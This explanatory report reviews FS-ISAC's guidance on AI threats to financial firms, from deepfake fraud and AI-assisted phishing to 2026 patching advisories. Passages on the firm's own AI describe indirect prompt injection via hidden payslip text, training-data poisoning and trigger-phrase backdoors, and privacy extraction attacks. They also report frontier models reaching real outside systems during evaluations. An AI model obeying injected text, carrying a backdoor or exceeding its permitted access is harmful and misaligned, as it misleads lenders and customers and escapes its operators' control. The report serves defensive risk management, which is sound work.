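# FS-ISAC's guidance on controls against AI threats to financial firms

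## What FS-ISAC published and whom it is for

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), founded in 1999, is a member-run non-profit through which banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms share information about cyber threats. Its members represent $100 trillion in assets in 75 countries, according to its press release of 15 February 2024, which announced six white papers on artificial intelligence (FS-ISAC, 2024). One of them, *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (FS-ISAC, 2024; "the controls paper"), is a short guide to the threats AI poses to financial firms and the controls against them. A control is a rule, procedure or piece of technology that makes a harm less likely or less severe.

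FS-ISAC's AI Risk Working Group, a committee of AI and security specialists from member firms, wrote the series. The group explains in the series overview, *Financial Services and AI* (2024), that it formed to analyse the threats and opportunities in AI and to add its members' knowledge to existing material. From the previous year or so, that material included the EU's AI Act, a White House executive order and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), which is voluntary and meant for any industry.

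FS-ISAC called the papers the first of their kind for the financial industry, which is a little overstated. US insurance regulators had adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI two months earlier, as the U.S. Treasury noted in *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024). That bulletin, though, dealt more with governance and legal compliance than with attackers. FS-ISAC could add practitioners' judgement. Michael Silverman, its vice president of strategy and innovation, told Insurance Journal (2024) that the group had combined its members' best practices and experience and had also drawn on other papers.

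### The six papers

In the overview, FS-ISAC assigns each paper to particular departments of a firm. Two of the titles refer to generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code.

| Paper | What it offers | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial AI Frameworks: Taxonomy, Threat Landscape, and Control Frameworks* (the taxonomy) | A classification of AI threats, with controls for each | Cybersecurity, software engineering, IT |
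| *Building AI into Cyber Defense* | Ways for defenders to use AI, and the choice between building and buying | Cybersecurity |
| *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (the controls paper) | The main AI threats to a firm and ways to reduce them | Cybersecurity, fraud, legal, customer service |
| *Responsible AI Principles* | Principles for ethical and accountable use | Executive leadership, legal, human resources, customer service, software engineering, data privacy, IT |
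| *Generative AI Vendor Evaluation and Qualitative Risk Assessment* | A questionnaire and workbook for judging vendors | Procurement, IT, data privacy |
| *Framework of Acceptable Use Policy for External Generative AI* | Sample policy text on outside AI tools, with guidance for permissive and strict firms | Executive leadership, legal, human resources, data privacy, IT |

FS-ISAC treats the taxonomy as the basis for the other five papers because it sets the definitions. A risk officer who reads only the controls paper will miss the vendor questionnaire and the model policy for staff, which are in separate papers.

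The controls paper is also relevant to staff other than cybersecurity experts, the only readers FS-ISAC addresses in the executive summary. Fraud teams will probably get the most from the passages on deepfakes and phishing, and legal and customer service staff from the later pages on regulation, chatbots and false answers.

### Inside the controls paper

Nine of the document's 14 pages are text, and the rest are mostly references. It credits eight people: two from Goldman Sachs, one each from Mastercard, American Express, Wells Fargo and FirstBank, and two from FS-ISAC. Benjamin Dynkin of Wells Fargo chaired the group, and Hiranmayi Palanki of American Express was vice chair. Most of the eight work for large US banks or card companies, and none works for an insurer.

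Every page after the cover is marked TLP White. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a colour code that security teams use to show how widely a document may be shared, and white means that anyone may read it and pass it on. A firm can therefore use the paper without being a member of FS-ISAC, and can give it to its vendors.

FS-ISAC divides the threats into five groups.

- **Attackers who use AI.** Criminals can have a large language model (LLM), a model that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt, write their phishing emails or malicious code. They can also make deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, video or images that imitate a real person. In early 2024 FS-ISAC judged that most real use was still limited and mainly served to trick people.
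- **Attacks on the firm's own AI systems.** Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM depart from its operator's instructions. A user may type it (direct injection), or an attacker may hide it in a web page or file that the model reads (indirect injection), where no human need be able to see it. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. Privacy attacks extract what a model has memorised, such as credit card numbers.
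- **The AI supply chain.** Many AI products depend on open-source code, public datasets and other companies' models. Someone who slips malicious code into a shared library, or bad data into a shared dataset, can reach every product that relies on it.
- **Accidental risks of generative AI.** No attacker is necessary here. A hallucination is false output that a model presents as fact, and it can end up in a business decision or in an answer to a customer. FS-ISAC also covers bias, leaks of training data and people's habit of treating chatbots as human.
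- **Outside factors.** A new law can force a firm to alter or remove a system that it has already built. Tension over Taiwan, home of the largest chip manufacturer, could cut the supply of computing hardware.

The threat categories overlap, so anyone who copies the contents page into a risk register will count some threats twice. Prompt injection has its own heading but also appears under attacks on AI systems and under open-source compromise, and poisoning has two headings.

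The advice is also uneven in form. For most of the accidental and outside risks, FS-ISAC gives a list of threats and a matching list of mitigations. For attacks on AI systems, it gives one box of seven brief recommendations, such as "sanity checks on training data", and doesn't say which attack each one addresses.

### What the paper does not settle

The guidance is voluntary, and FS-ISAC writes that it is "not meant to be comprehensive". The controls paper does not rank the threats, but the overview lists four concerns, unscored, that FS-ISAC chose for their probability or prevalence: deepfakes, employees' own use of generative AI, new kinds of phishing, and AI output that contains proprietary, copyrighted or wrong information.

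The controls paper also sets no thresholds. FS-ISAC asks for "regular" training and "appropriate" access controls but does not specify how often or how strict. A risk officer has to estimate both inherent risk, which is the risk before a firm applies any control, and residual risk, which is what remains once the controls are in place. The paper gives no method for estimating either, so a firm could adopt every measure in it and still not know whether it had done enough. FS-ISAC leaves that judgment to each firm, according to its size, needs and appetite for risk.

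The guidance gives little evidence that its controls work. It reports a measured effect for only one technique, a way of catching hallucinations as a model writes. Many of its 38 references are to news stories and security companies' blogs, which document threats better than defences. The advice may still be sound, and much of it is ordinary security practice, but a firm that has to justify spending on a particular control will need evidence from elsewhere.

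FS-ISAC described the whole series as "point-in-time views" and promised to update and expand it. Silverman told Insurance Journal that he expected updates as the technology changed. The working group has since published more, including *Charting the Course of AI*, a March 2025 paper for business leaders that FS-ISAC (2025) presented as help with the phases of deploying an AI system. FS-ISAC now also offers guidance on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, on its AI web page.

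### Governance, technical and process controls

Security and risk staff commonly group controls as governance, technical or process. FS-ISAC does not arrange the controls paper this way, but the grouping is useful because different people in a firm own each kind. The Treasury report supplies examples from financial institutions. Treasury staff and partners held 42 interviews in late 2023 with financial firms, technology companies and others.

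Governance controls define who is responsible and what the firm allows. Some of the institutions that the U.S. Treasury interviewed had put AI risk under a single AI lead. At others, responsibility fell to an existing officer, such as the chief information security officer, or to the board of directors. The controls paper's advice to align internal policies with ethical standards falls under governance.

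Technical controls work through software or hardware, so they do not depend on an employee remembering a rule. A bank may already run data-loss prevention software, which detects and blocks sensitive information leaving the firm. Treasury advises that if a bank bars staff from putting customer information into an outside search tool, it should also bar them from putting it into generative AI tools. Most of the interviewed firms had gone further, avoiding public versions of these tools in favor of enterprise versions in their own cloud environments. FS-ISAC's version and access controls for AI systems are also technical controls.

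Process controls are steps that people carry out. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry body whose paper Treasury printed as an annex, describes an institution that built an AI tool to do the initial sorting of suspicious emails. The institution kept human analysts to verify the results because the tool was accurate but not infallible. The council also warned that reviewers differ in experience and may come to trust the model's output too much. FS-ISAC's controls paper recommends a process control against disinformation, an exercise in which security, forensics, legal and communications staff rehearse their response to a campaign against the firm.

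The kinds of control depend on one another. Data-loss prevention software needs a policy to enforce and someone to review what it blocks, so a firm that buys only the software is less protected than it thinks.

### Who has taken it up

In its March 2024 report, the U.S. Treasury told financial institutions that FS-ISAC's vendor guide and assessment tool "may be helpful" when they deal with suppliers of generative AI. This was the clearest official endorsement of any paper in the series. The report also cited the overview in a footnote, but it did not name the controls paper. FS-ISAC was among the report's outside participants, so Treasury knew the organisation well. The interviews for the report took place before the papers came out, so they cannot show whether firms used the papers. Several firms said at the time that they were developing their own AI risk frameworks from general sources,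 including the NIST AI RMF.

Two years later, in February 2026, Treasury released an AI risk framework for financial firms with 230 control objectives, which are statements of what a firm's controls should achieve. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* mentioned FS-ISAC's white papers on adversarial threats and responsible AI among the material that the industry already had. FS-ISAC belongs to the FSSCC, one of the two groups that led the work, so some of its thinking may have reached the framework that way, though membership alone does not prove it.

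The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises US credit unions, keeps a page of AI resources for them. The page refers them to NIST, Treasury and several other bodies. It does not refer them directly to anything from FS-ISAC, but it does point to the resources of the public-private group behind the 2026 framework.

Health-ISAC, the health sector's counterpart to FS-ISAC, added the controls paper and the other five in the series to its members' document library in September 2025, 19 months after their release. It also added a later FS-ISAC paper on roles and responsibilities. The American Hospital Association's notice, *H-ISAC TLP White FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025), gives the purpose as "situational awareness". The notice shows that Health-ISAC still thought the papers worth reading, but not that any hospital changed a control because of them.

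Trade coverage has continued. For instance, ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC releases guidance for implementing AI solutions* (2025) reported the March 2025 paper to American bankers. Such coverage does not show how many firms use the guidance, and FS-ISAC gives no usage figures on its AI page. U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (December 2024) cites an IBM survey of 600 bank executives in which almost 78% of institutions were implementing generative AI for at least one purpose, but that figure does not show whether they follow any particular guidance. No survey of how many firms apply the controls paper has been found, though one may exist.

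## Defending people and networks against attackers who use AI

Attackers' AI usually reaches a firm first through email, then through phone and video calls, and later in its networks. The controls paper covers all of these, but in this part FS-ISAC gives recommendations only for deepfakes and disinformation. It describes phishing, malicious code and the automated search for software flaws but offers no controls for them. Most of the missing advice is in other FS-ISAC documents: the overview and the taxonomy from the same month, a deepfake paper from October 2024, and an advisory on software flaws from April 2026, updated in July.

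### Phishing and payment fraud

Phishing messages trick people into handing over information, opening a malicious file or sending money. In business email compromise, the fraudster poses as a colleague, executive or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. Staff have long relied on typing errors to spot these messages, but LLMs make few. FS-ISAC's overview therefore advises firms to teach employees to judge the request instead of the grammar, for example by asking whether the chief executive would really contact them for that information or ask them to do that.

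Employees who question odd requests can still miss a fraudulent one that looks plausible. An accounts clerk who pays invoices all day has no reason to find one more invoice strange, so payments need a procedure that applies even when nothing looks wrong. FS-ISAC's *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024) lists one such procedure, which is calling back to confirm a transaction.

Calling back to verify a request only helps if the bank chooses the channel, and a number already in its records is much safer than one in the message. In a 2020 case that FS-ISAC cites, a Hong Kong bank manager transferred $35 million after a phone call that used a deepfake of a company director's voice, along with emails that supported the request. The emails couldn't verify the call because they were part of the same fraud.

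The taxonomy, FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), rates the inherent risk of LLM-assisted social engineering as high and lists three controls:

- Simulation tests, in which the firm sends its own staff harmless phishing messages. A firm that still fills these with spelling mistakes is testing for the wrong skill.
- Continual awareness training.
- Multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key. It limits the damage when someone gives away a password, but does nothing when an employee who has logged in properly sends the money himself.

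The entry gives no measured effect for any of the three, but a firm can collect its own figures, such as how many staff report a test message and how quickly.

### Deepfakes

In its controls paper, FS-ISAC is wary of deepfake detectors. They tend to cover a narrow domain, such as audio, so a product bought for the call centre may be useless in video meetings. They are also hard to test, because a fair test needs new fakes that resemble the firm's own calls and meetings. An attacker who has the same product can keep testing fakes against it until one passes, so a good result in a vendor's trial is weak evidence that the product will catch the most careful attackers.

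FS-ISAC advises firms to work out where detecting fakes would help them most and to buy the best detection tools available, knowing their limits. The rest of its near-term advice does not require anyone to spot a fake. It recommends training staff to follow set procedures, no matter who appears to be asking.

FS-ISAC's taxonomy rates deepfakes as a high inherent risk and gives two controls. The first is to build detection into identity checks. The second, preventing manipulation by fake identities, is an aim rather than a control, so someone who read only the taxonomy would take detection to be the main defence. The controls paper is the better guide on deepfakes because it allows for attackers who adapt.

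FS-ISAC's October 2024 paper for executives and board members is more practical than the two earlier papers. It sorts deepfake threats into nine categories, six concerning the firm and three concerning the technology for detecting or preventing fakes, and lists controls for each. It also makes the useful point, missing from the earlier papers, that a firm can protect some routes well enough that it does not need to detect deepfakes there.

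In April 2023 a Wall Street Journal reporter used an AI clone of herself to fool her own bank's voice identification. If the bank also requires a second proof of identity, even a perfect copy of the voice is not enough. The same reasoning applies to video meetings. In a case from February 2024, fraudsters obtained $25 million by impersonating a chief financial officer on a Zoom call. FS-ISAC recommends that firms authenticate everyone who joins an internal video conference, and warns that neither a familiar face nor knowledge of the meeting proves identity.

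FS-ISAC suggests training staff with examples that fit their jobs. Wealth managers would prepare for deepfakes of rich clients requesting a transfer, and accounting staff for deepfakes of executives requesting a confidential one. This is probably more useful than a general course on spotting odd blinking or lip movements, which may go out of date as deepfakes improve.

FS-ISAC advises firms that do use detectors to run several different models, attack their vendors' products to learn the products' limits, and restrict how often anyone can query a model. Restricting queries slows down attackers who practice on the firm's own system, but it can't stop an attacker who has a separate copy of the model. A detector may also treat the synthetic voice of a customer who speaks through a device because of a speech disorder as fraud, so FS-ISAC recommends other ways of authenticating these customers.

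Provenance marks may help in the longer term. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) promotes metadata that records where a piece of media came from, while watermarks are signals hidden in the media itself. In October 2024, FS-ISAC called watermarking "nascent", and one of its nine categories covered attacks that remove or alter the marks. A mark can help show that a video is genuine, but a missing mark is weak evidence that a video is fake unless the firm marks everything it publishes.

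Neither paper gives an accuracy rate for any detector. FS-ISAC concluded in October 2024 that many countermeasures were at an early stage and left considerable risk. It also cited a survey in which six in ten executives said their firms had no protocols for deepfakes. A protocol costs much less than a detector and is the sensible place to start.

### Disinformation, with a worked example

FS-ISAC's guidance on disinformation includes a scenario as well as controls. In the scenario, a bank has suffered a data breach. A local news broadcast then shows a deepfake of its chief information security officer ranting about the bank's security, and fake articles supporting the story flood social media. Many people believe the video, and the reputation of the bank suffers, then that of the whole industry.

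FS-ISAC recommends that firms monitor, watermark, train, collaborate and hold an exercise. The scenario can serve as the exercise and test the other four measures. A bank could run it in a morning, with an organiser showing the clip without warning and releasing the articles an hour later.

1. Monitor any content that claims to come from senior leaders or to be about them. The organiser notes who raised the alarm and how long it took. If the first alert came from a customer, the monitoring failed.
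2. Watermark genuine videos, so that people can identify fakes sooner. The communications team now tries to use this, and finds that it helps less than expected. The clip looks like a private outburst, and nobody would expect a leaked rant to carry the bank's mark. A live appearance by the real CISO would probably do more.
3. Train employees regularly. Call-centre and branch staff should know where to report the clip and what to tell a worried customer.
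4. Collaborate with FS-ISAC and others, including the large technology platforms. The team tries to reach them, and the broadcaster too, using only the contacts it already has. It should try this at a weekend at least once.

The breach in the scenario is real, so a statement that calls the video false must not seem to deny the breach as well. Lawyers, forensic staff and press officers have to agree on the wording quickly. The CISO is busy with the breach, so a bank that has not named a deputy will notice during the drill and can name one before a real attack.

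None of the five measures is certain to stop a fake from spreading. FS-ISAC acknowledges that virality is difficult to thwart, but says firms can still do something to prevent such campaigns and reduce the damage. They may have only minutes to respond. In May 2023 a fake of an explosion at the Pentagon sent the Dow Jones index down 85 points in four minutes, according to FS-ISAC's deepfake paper. Legal review takes longer than that, so the bank should draft and approve most of its statement beforehand.

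### Malicious code

In early 2024 FS-ISAC saw AI-written malware mainly as help for less skilled criminals, who would produce a larger number of simple attacks. Someone with technical knowledge still had to check and correct the code. FS-ISAC was also doubtful about the criminal chatbots then on sale. WormGPT's developer had advertised it as having no limits, but he admitted that it had some and stopped selling it in August 2023. Rivals such as FraudGPT were probably ordinary public models under another name.

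The controls paper recommends nothing against any of this. The taxonomy has an entry on malicious code from LLMs, which FS-ISAC rates as a low inherent risk unless the firm runs LLM-written code without proper security testing. That exception suggests the entry is mostly about code the firm's own developers get from a model. Two of its four controls, security testing of generated code and checks on open-source packages, deal with that problem.

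The other two controls do help against malware from outside. Host intrusion prevention blocks suspicious activity on a computer, but it has to recognise the activity first. In a 2023 demonstration called BlackMamba, AI-generated malware got past at least one leading detection product. Least privilege, which gives each user and program only the access it needs, limits what malware can do after it gets in, but it weakens when people change jobs and keep their old permissions. The "low" is not a suitable risk-register rating for AI-written malware in general.

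### How attackers' use of AI has changed

The controls paper judged that attackers were making limited use of AI, mainly for social engineering. That was fair in early 2024, although some of the evidence was weak. FS-ISAC inferred that criminals had probably begun to use AI-written phishing messages. It based this on a single campaign, which AI detectors had estimated was 71% likely to be AI-written.

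Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of 22 September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Early in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws vendors were finding.

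Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using AI agents to break into systems. Cheap, capable open models and widely available hacking software had lowered the cost of such attacks.

The most capable models can do more than these attackers have shown. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, found that both OpenAI models could compromise a hardened simulated company network unaided. In the test, the models' safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

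So "limited" is no longer accurate. It is harder to say whether social engineering is still attackers' main use of AI, because the NCSC's warnings are about break-ins and don't break attacks down by type. They also cover all sectors, and banks may differ from the average. But the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that the tools didn't let attackers do anything they couldn't do before. Firms need the same basic controls as in 2024, but have less time to apply them.

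### Software flaws and the 2026 advisories

FS-ISAC's controls paper covers the search for software flaws in a few paragraphs about fuzzing, a legitimate method of testing programs with malformed input, but offers no defence against its misuse. FS-ISAC filled this gap two years later with *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). It issued the advisory on 19 April in response to announcements that frontier models could find flaws and combine them into working attacks. The advisory sets out nine actions, with a reason for each.

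FS-ISAC's first recommendation is to clear the patching backlog. Firms should patch internet-facing systems before internal ones and end long-standing exceptions wherever a patch exists. FS-ISAC tells them not to assume that another safeguard makes up for a missing patch. This work takes priority over non-critical upgrades and product launches, so security teams need the business side's agreement.

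The guidance calls for a bigger change in how firms decide which flaws to fix first. Many firms rank flaws by their severity score in the standard Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and fix low-scoring ones later. FS-ISAC argues that this made sense when attacks took time to develop and attackers had to choose their targets. It says AI removes much of that constraint, so firms should assume that attackers are exploiting every flaw or soon will be, and give extra weight to flaws an outsider can reach.

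Because some attacks will succeed, FS-ISAC also asks firms to divide their networks so that an intruder can't move freely, to block attacks in progress as well as record them, and to plan how to contain them. It recommends using AI to sort alerts and to isolate affected systems when predefined conditions are met.

In July FS-ISAC published an updated version, *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, with twelve actions. It draws on lessons from member firms with access to frontier models, though FS-ISAC does not say which changes came from those lessons. Several changes make the April advice stricter.

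| Subject | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a flaw | Days, not weeks | Hours or days, according to exposure and risk |
| Age of software | No more than two major versions behind | The current major version or the one before |
| Open-source software | A controlled delay before adopting new software | The same delay, plus an inventory of direct and indirect components and the replacement of abandoned ones |
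| High-risk accounts | No separate action | Individual, time-limited access with strong authentication; an inventory of machine credentials; a central process to revoke them |
| Accountability | Patching speed in team objectives and in reports to the board | Also, leaders answer for the technology they own and fund, with enough money and staff to sustain the pace |
| The firm's own AI agents | No separate action | A separate action on limiting what they may do |

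The action on accounts looks well chosen, because faster patching doesn't stop attackers from using an exposed password or key. In the summer of 2026, models from four AI companies reached real outside systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

FS-ISAC advises firms to keep software almost current, but also to wait before adopting new open-source software so that others have time to find its flaws. These two recommendations are in tension. The likely answer is to install security fixes at once and delay new products and features. However, FS-ISAC does not say this explicitly, and many releases contain both fixes and features, so a firm needs its own rule for when to install them.

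The new deadlines are a response to the shrinking gap between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, but FS-ISAC does not measure that gap either. "Hours or days" is a judgement by practitioners, which may well be right for an internet-facing payment system but is harder to defend for an isolated internal one.

### Outages and small banks

Faster patching is risky because every change to a banking system can break something, and a bank that shortens its testing may cause the outage it hoped to prevent. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned of "operational and resilience challenges" if firms' change, testing and recovery processes can't adapt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that he still told firms to prepare for faster patching.

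In both versions of its guidance, FS-ISAC asks firms to build automated tests for every code change, and in July it added automated approval and deployment where possible. It also accepts some disruption, telling firms to update their plans for cases in which quick containment interrupts a service. Relying on automation is reasonable for a bank that already has good automated tests. A bank without them should build them before it promises to patch within hours, and meanwhile reduce what outsiders can reach.

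Small banks have a further difficulty because the advisory makes no separate provision for them. Few can staff a round-the-clock patching team, and many run on software that only a supplier can fix. They can still follow parts of the advice, such as buying managed hosting and content delivery networks, which stand between a firm's systems and the internet, and removing unneeded remote access, which costs little. For the rest they depend on suppliers, and FS-ISAC published two further papers on that subject in April 2026. A small bank can put patching deadlines into its contracts but can't apply the patches itself, so it should plan how to operate with a supplier's system switched off.

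## Protecting the firm's own AI systems from attack

Fast patching does not help against attackers who hide instructions in a document that a bank's chatbot reads, or who tamper with a model's training data. The controls paper offers seven brief countermeasures to such attacks and a set of questions about third-party data. Most of the detail a security team would need is in the taxonomy, but the controls paper never cites it, so a firm that starts with the controls paper could miss that detail.

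### Seven countermeasures

For each countermeasure that FS-ISAC lists, the table gives the usual meaning in security work and the closest detail in the taxonomy.

| Countermeasure | Usual meaning | Closest detail in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks on training data | Looking for wrong, mislabelled or out-of-place records before training | Vetting outside sources; cleaning data; limiting who can touch fine-tuning data |
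| Version and access controls | Recording which model and data are in use, and who may change them | Access according to a person's role; cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether anyone has altered a model file |
| Penetration testing | Having testers attack the system before criminals do | Periodic tests of the LLM, with named attacks to include |
| Robust modelling | Training methods that make a model less sensitive to bad data | Combining several models; training on hostile examples; adding noise to inputs |
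| Stress tests of guardrails | Checking that filters and alarms still work on unusual input | Guardrails built from known hostile prompts |
| Defensive programming | Ordinary code around the model that checks what goes in and out | Input checks in plug-ins; authentication of every request to the model |
| Cross-training of staff | Teaching AI staff about security, and security staff about AI | No matching control, though the definitions would serve as course material |

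In the taxonomy, FS-ISAC warns that two robust modelling techniques, training on hostile examples and adding noise, reduce a model's performance. It says both are meant for models that classify or predict, so they suit a bank's fraud-scoring model better than its chatbot.

### Questions about third-party data

A bank seldom collects all the data behind its AI. FS-ISAC tells firms to look into four matters:

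- The source. A security tool may have learned what normal network traffic looks like from other companies, and this bank's normal traffic may be different.
- Validation, meaning how the data's owners decide what to let in and what to leave out. Large public datasets such as Wikipedia have checks, but mistakes and malicious edits sometimes get past them.
- Security scanning. The bank should know whether and when its vendor scans for malicious content, and should run its own scan as well.
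- Versioning. The bank should know which version of a dataset its model learned from, and what the owner has added or removed since.

The version matters most when someone discovers poisoned data in a dataset, or when the owner withdraws part of it over copyright. Deleting those records does not change a model that has already learned from them. Each training example slightly adjusts a huge number of values inside the model, and these adjustments mix, so the effect of particular records can't be separated out. FS-ISAC concludes that only retraining the entire model ensures complete removal, and this takes a great deal of computing.

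A bank that rents a model can't retrain it and has to wait for the vendor to do it. A bank that has only fine-tuned a model, which means training a finished model further on its own data, can repeat that step from a clean copy if it kept one. Documents that the bank might have to withdraw are better kept in a store that the model searches when it answers, because the bank can delete them there.

Vendors may not answer questions about their training data. FS-ISAC acknowledges in the overview that firms may know little or nothing about the data used to train their LLMs. Some developers of open-source models publish their training data, which lets a firm check it for poisoning. The best time to ask other vendors is before signing the contract.

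### How the taxonomy's entries work

Each control table in the taxonomy lists a threat, the weakness it exploits, the controls against it and a rating of inherent risk. The entry on prompt injection, for example, links the attack to a known software weakness (poor control over the code a program generates) and lists twelve controls. The ratings are low, medium or high, and FS-ISAC provides a matrix that combines likelihood with exposure.

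FS-ISAC also maps the entries to public catalogues, so a bank can record AI threats in the system it already uses to track other flaws. The main catalogues are the top-ten list for LLM applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit; catalogues of attack techniques from MITRE, an American research organisation; and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software flaw.

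The OWASP numbers in FS-ISAC's guidance are out of date. FS-ISAC lists training data poisoning as LLM03, but SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows excessive agency third and poisoning fifth in the 2026 order. A risk register that copied only the numbers may now point to the wrong threats.

BlackMamba, the demonstration malware from 2023, shows how much the taxonomy adds. It uses an outside LLM to write part of its code while it runs. Both papers describe it, but only in the taxonomy does FS-ISAC offer a defence, in layers:

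1. A secure email gateway may stop the malware on its way in.
2. A web proxy can block connections to outside LLMs, and access rules limit which users and programs may call one.
3. Authentication on automated links into Microsoft Teams makes it harder to send stolen data out through them.

Most of these layers don't depend on recognising the malware's code. FS-ISAC states that a layered approach protects against BlackMamba and similar attacks, but does not report any test of this.

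### Worked example: a chatbot that reads customer documents

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to help mortgage applicants. Customers upload payslips and bank statements, and the chatbot reads them and answers questions about the application. The bank can use an outside provider's model, which it shares with other companies, or run an open-source model on its own computers. FS-ISAC rates the inherent risks of the two choices differently.

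| Threat | Shared outside provider | Open-source model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Medium | High |
| Exposure of sensitive data | High | Medium |
| Leakage of personal information | High | Medium |
| Tampering with messages to and from the model | Medium | Low |

FS-ISAC explains the ratings in the first row by saying that outside providers patch their models against injection, while open-source models lack built-in defences. The data ratings are reversed, presumably because a shared provider receives the customers' documents and may store them.

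If the bank chooses the provider, it should start with data controls. It should remove or replace names and account numbers before any text leaves its systems, and make sure the provider does not store prompts. If storage is unavoidable, the bank should encrypt the prompts with keys it holds itself. Redaction is limited because the chatbot can't discuss an applicant's income without seeing it, and the bank mostly has to trust the provider's assurances about storage. The residual risk of exposure is probably medium with these controls and high without redaction.

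To guard against prompt injection, the bank adds its own filters, limits access, tests the chatbot regularly and has a person check its output where feasible. A dishonest applicant might still hide text in a payslip so that the chatbot reports a higher income. The residual risk is low if an underwriter reads the original document anyway, but it stays at least medium, however good the filters are, if the chatbot's summary goes straight into the lending decision.

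An in-house model keeps the documents inside the bank. The bank still has to protect its vector store, the database that holds the documents in searchable form. FS-ISAC recommends cleaning, encrypting and masking the data there. It also suggests fine-tuning on synthetic data, because a model can memorise real customer files. If the bank takes these steps and keeps each applicant's files separate, the remaining risk of exposure is low.

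The risk of prompt injection is harder to reduce in-house. The bank has to build and maintain defences that a provider would otherwise supply, and retest them whenever it changes the model. It also takes on the risk from the software supply chain, which FS-ISAC rates as high for open-source models. Controls for that risk include keeping an up-to-date inventory of components and fixing outdated packages. A large bank with AI security specialists could reduce the injection risk to medium. A small bank probably couldn't, and would do better with a provider and strict redaction.

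Most firms in Treasury's interviews chose enterprise tools in their own cloud, and these tools fit neither column. FS-ISAC recommends a dedicated model over a shared one where feasible but does not rate it, so these firms have to make their own estimate.

Training a model on customer records creates a further risk, however the model is hosted. In a membership inference attack, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on borrowers who defaulted, this reveals that the person defaulted. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's answers to reconstruct some of the training data. FS-ISAC lists two advanced defences: differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records, and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a provider work on data without decrypting it. FS-ISAC does not discuss the cost of either.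 Leaving customer records out of the training data is simpler and often possible.

### Prompts are not database queries

In the taxonomy, FS-ISAC advises firms to "treat inputs to prompts similarly to SQL", the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone enters text, such as in a web form, that the database runs as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats user input as data.

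In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argued in December 2025 that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because a database handles commands and data differently, while an LLM only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the data or training the model to give priority to their instructions, but neither method creates a firm boundary. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

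FS-ISAC's advice is correct when a chatbot turns a customer's question into a database query. Parameterised queries, which FS-ISAC lists for that purpose, do protect the database. The advice is also sound if it only means that developers should distrust all input. It does harm if a team concludes from it that cleaning a prompt can make the prompt safe. FS-ISAC itself warns that defences against specific injections are unlikely to be effective.

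David C would put more effort into ordinary software that limits what the model can do. He likes a rule from an online discussion between two developers that an LLM reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The mortgage chatbot should therefore have access only to the applicant's own file while it reads their payslip. He also recommends logging failed calls to other software, because attackers usually need several attempts and the failures can give an early warning.

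OWASP takes a similar view in its August 2026 list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do. OWASP again ranks prompt injection first, although recorded incidents alone would not put it in the top ten. OWASP says few clear cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop injection. This is plausible but difficult to check, because there would also be few recorded cases if the threat were rare.

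### Is poisoning really a low risk?

FS-ISAC rates training data poisoning as low for outside models and medium for models that a firm has fine-tuned. It justifies the low rating by saying that detecting poison in an outside model may be computationally infeasible. But being hard to detect doesn't make an attack less likely or less harmful. If anything, it raises the residual risk, because the firm loses a control.

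In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. In this case, the hidden behaviour was producing gibberish. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

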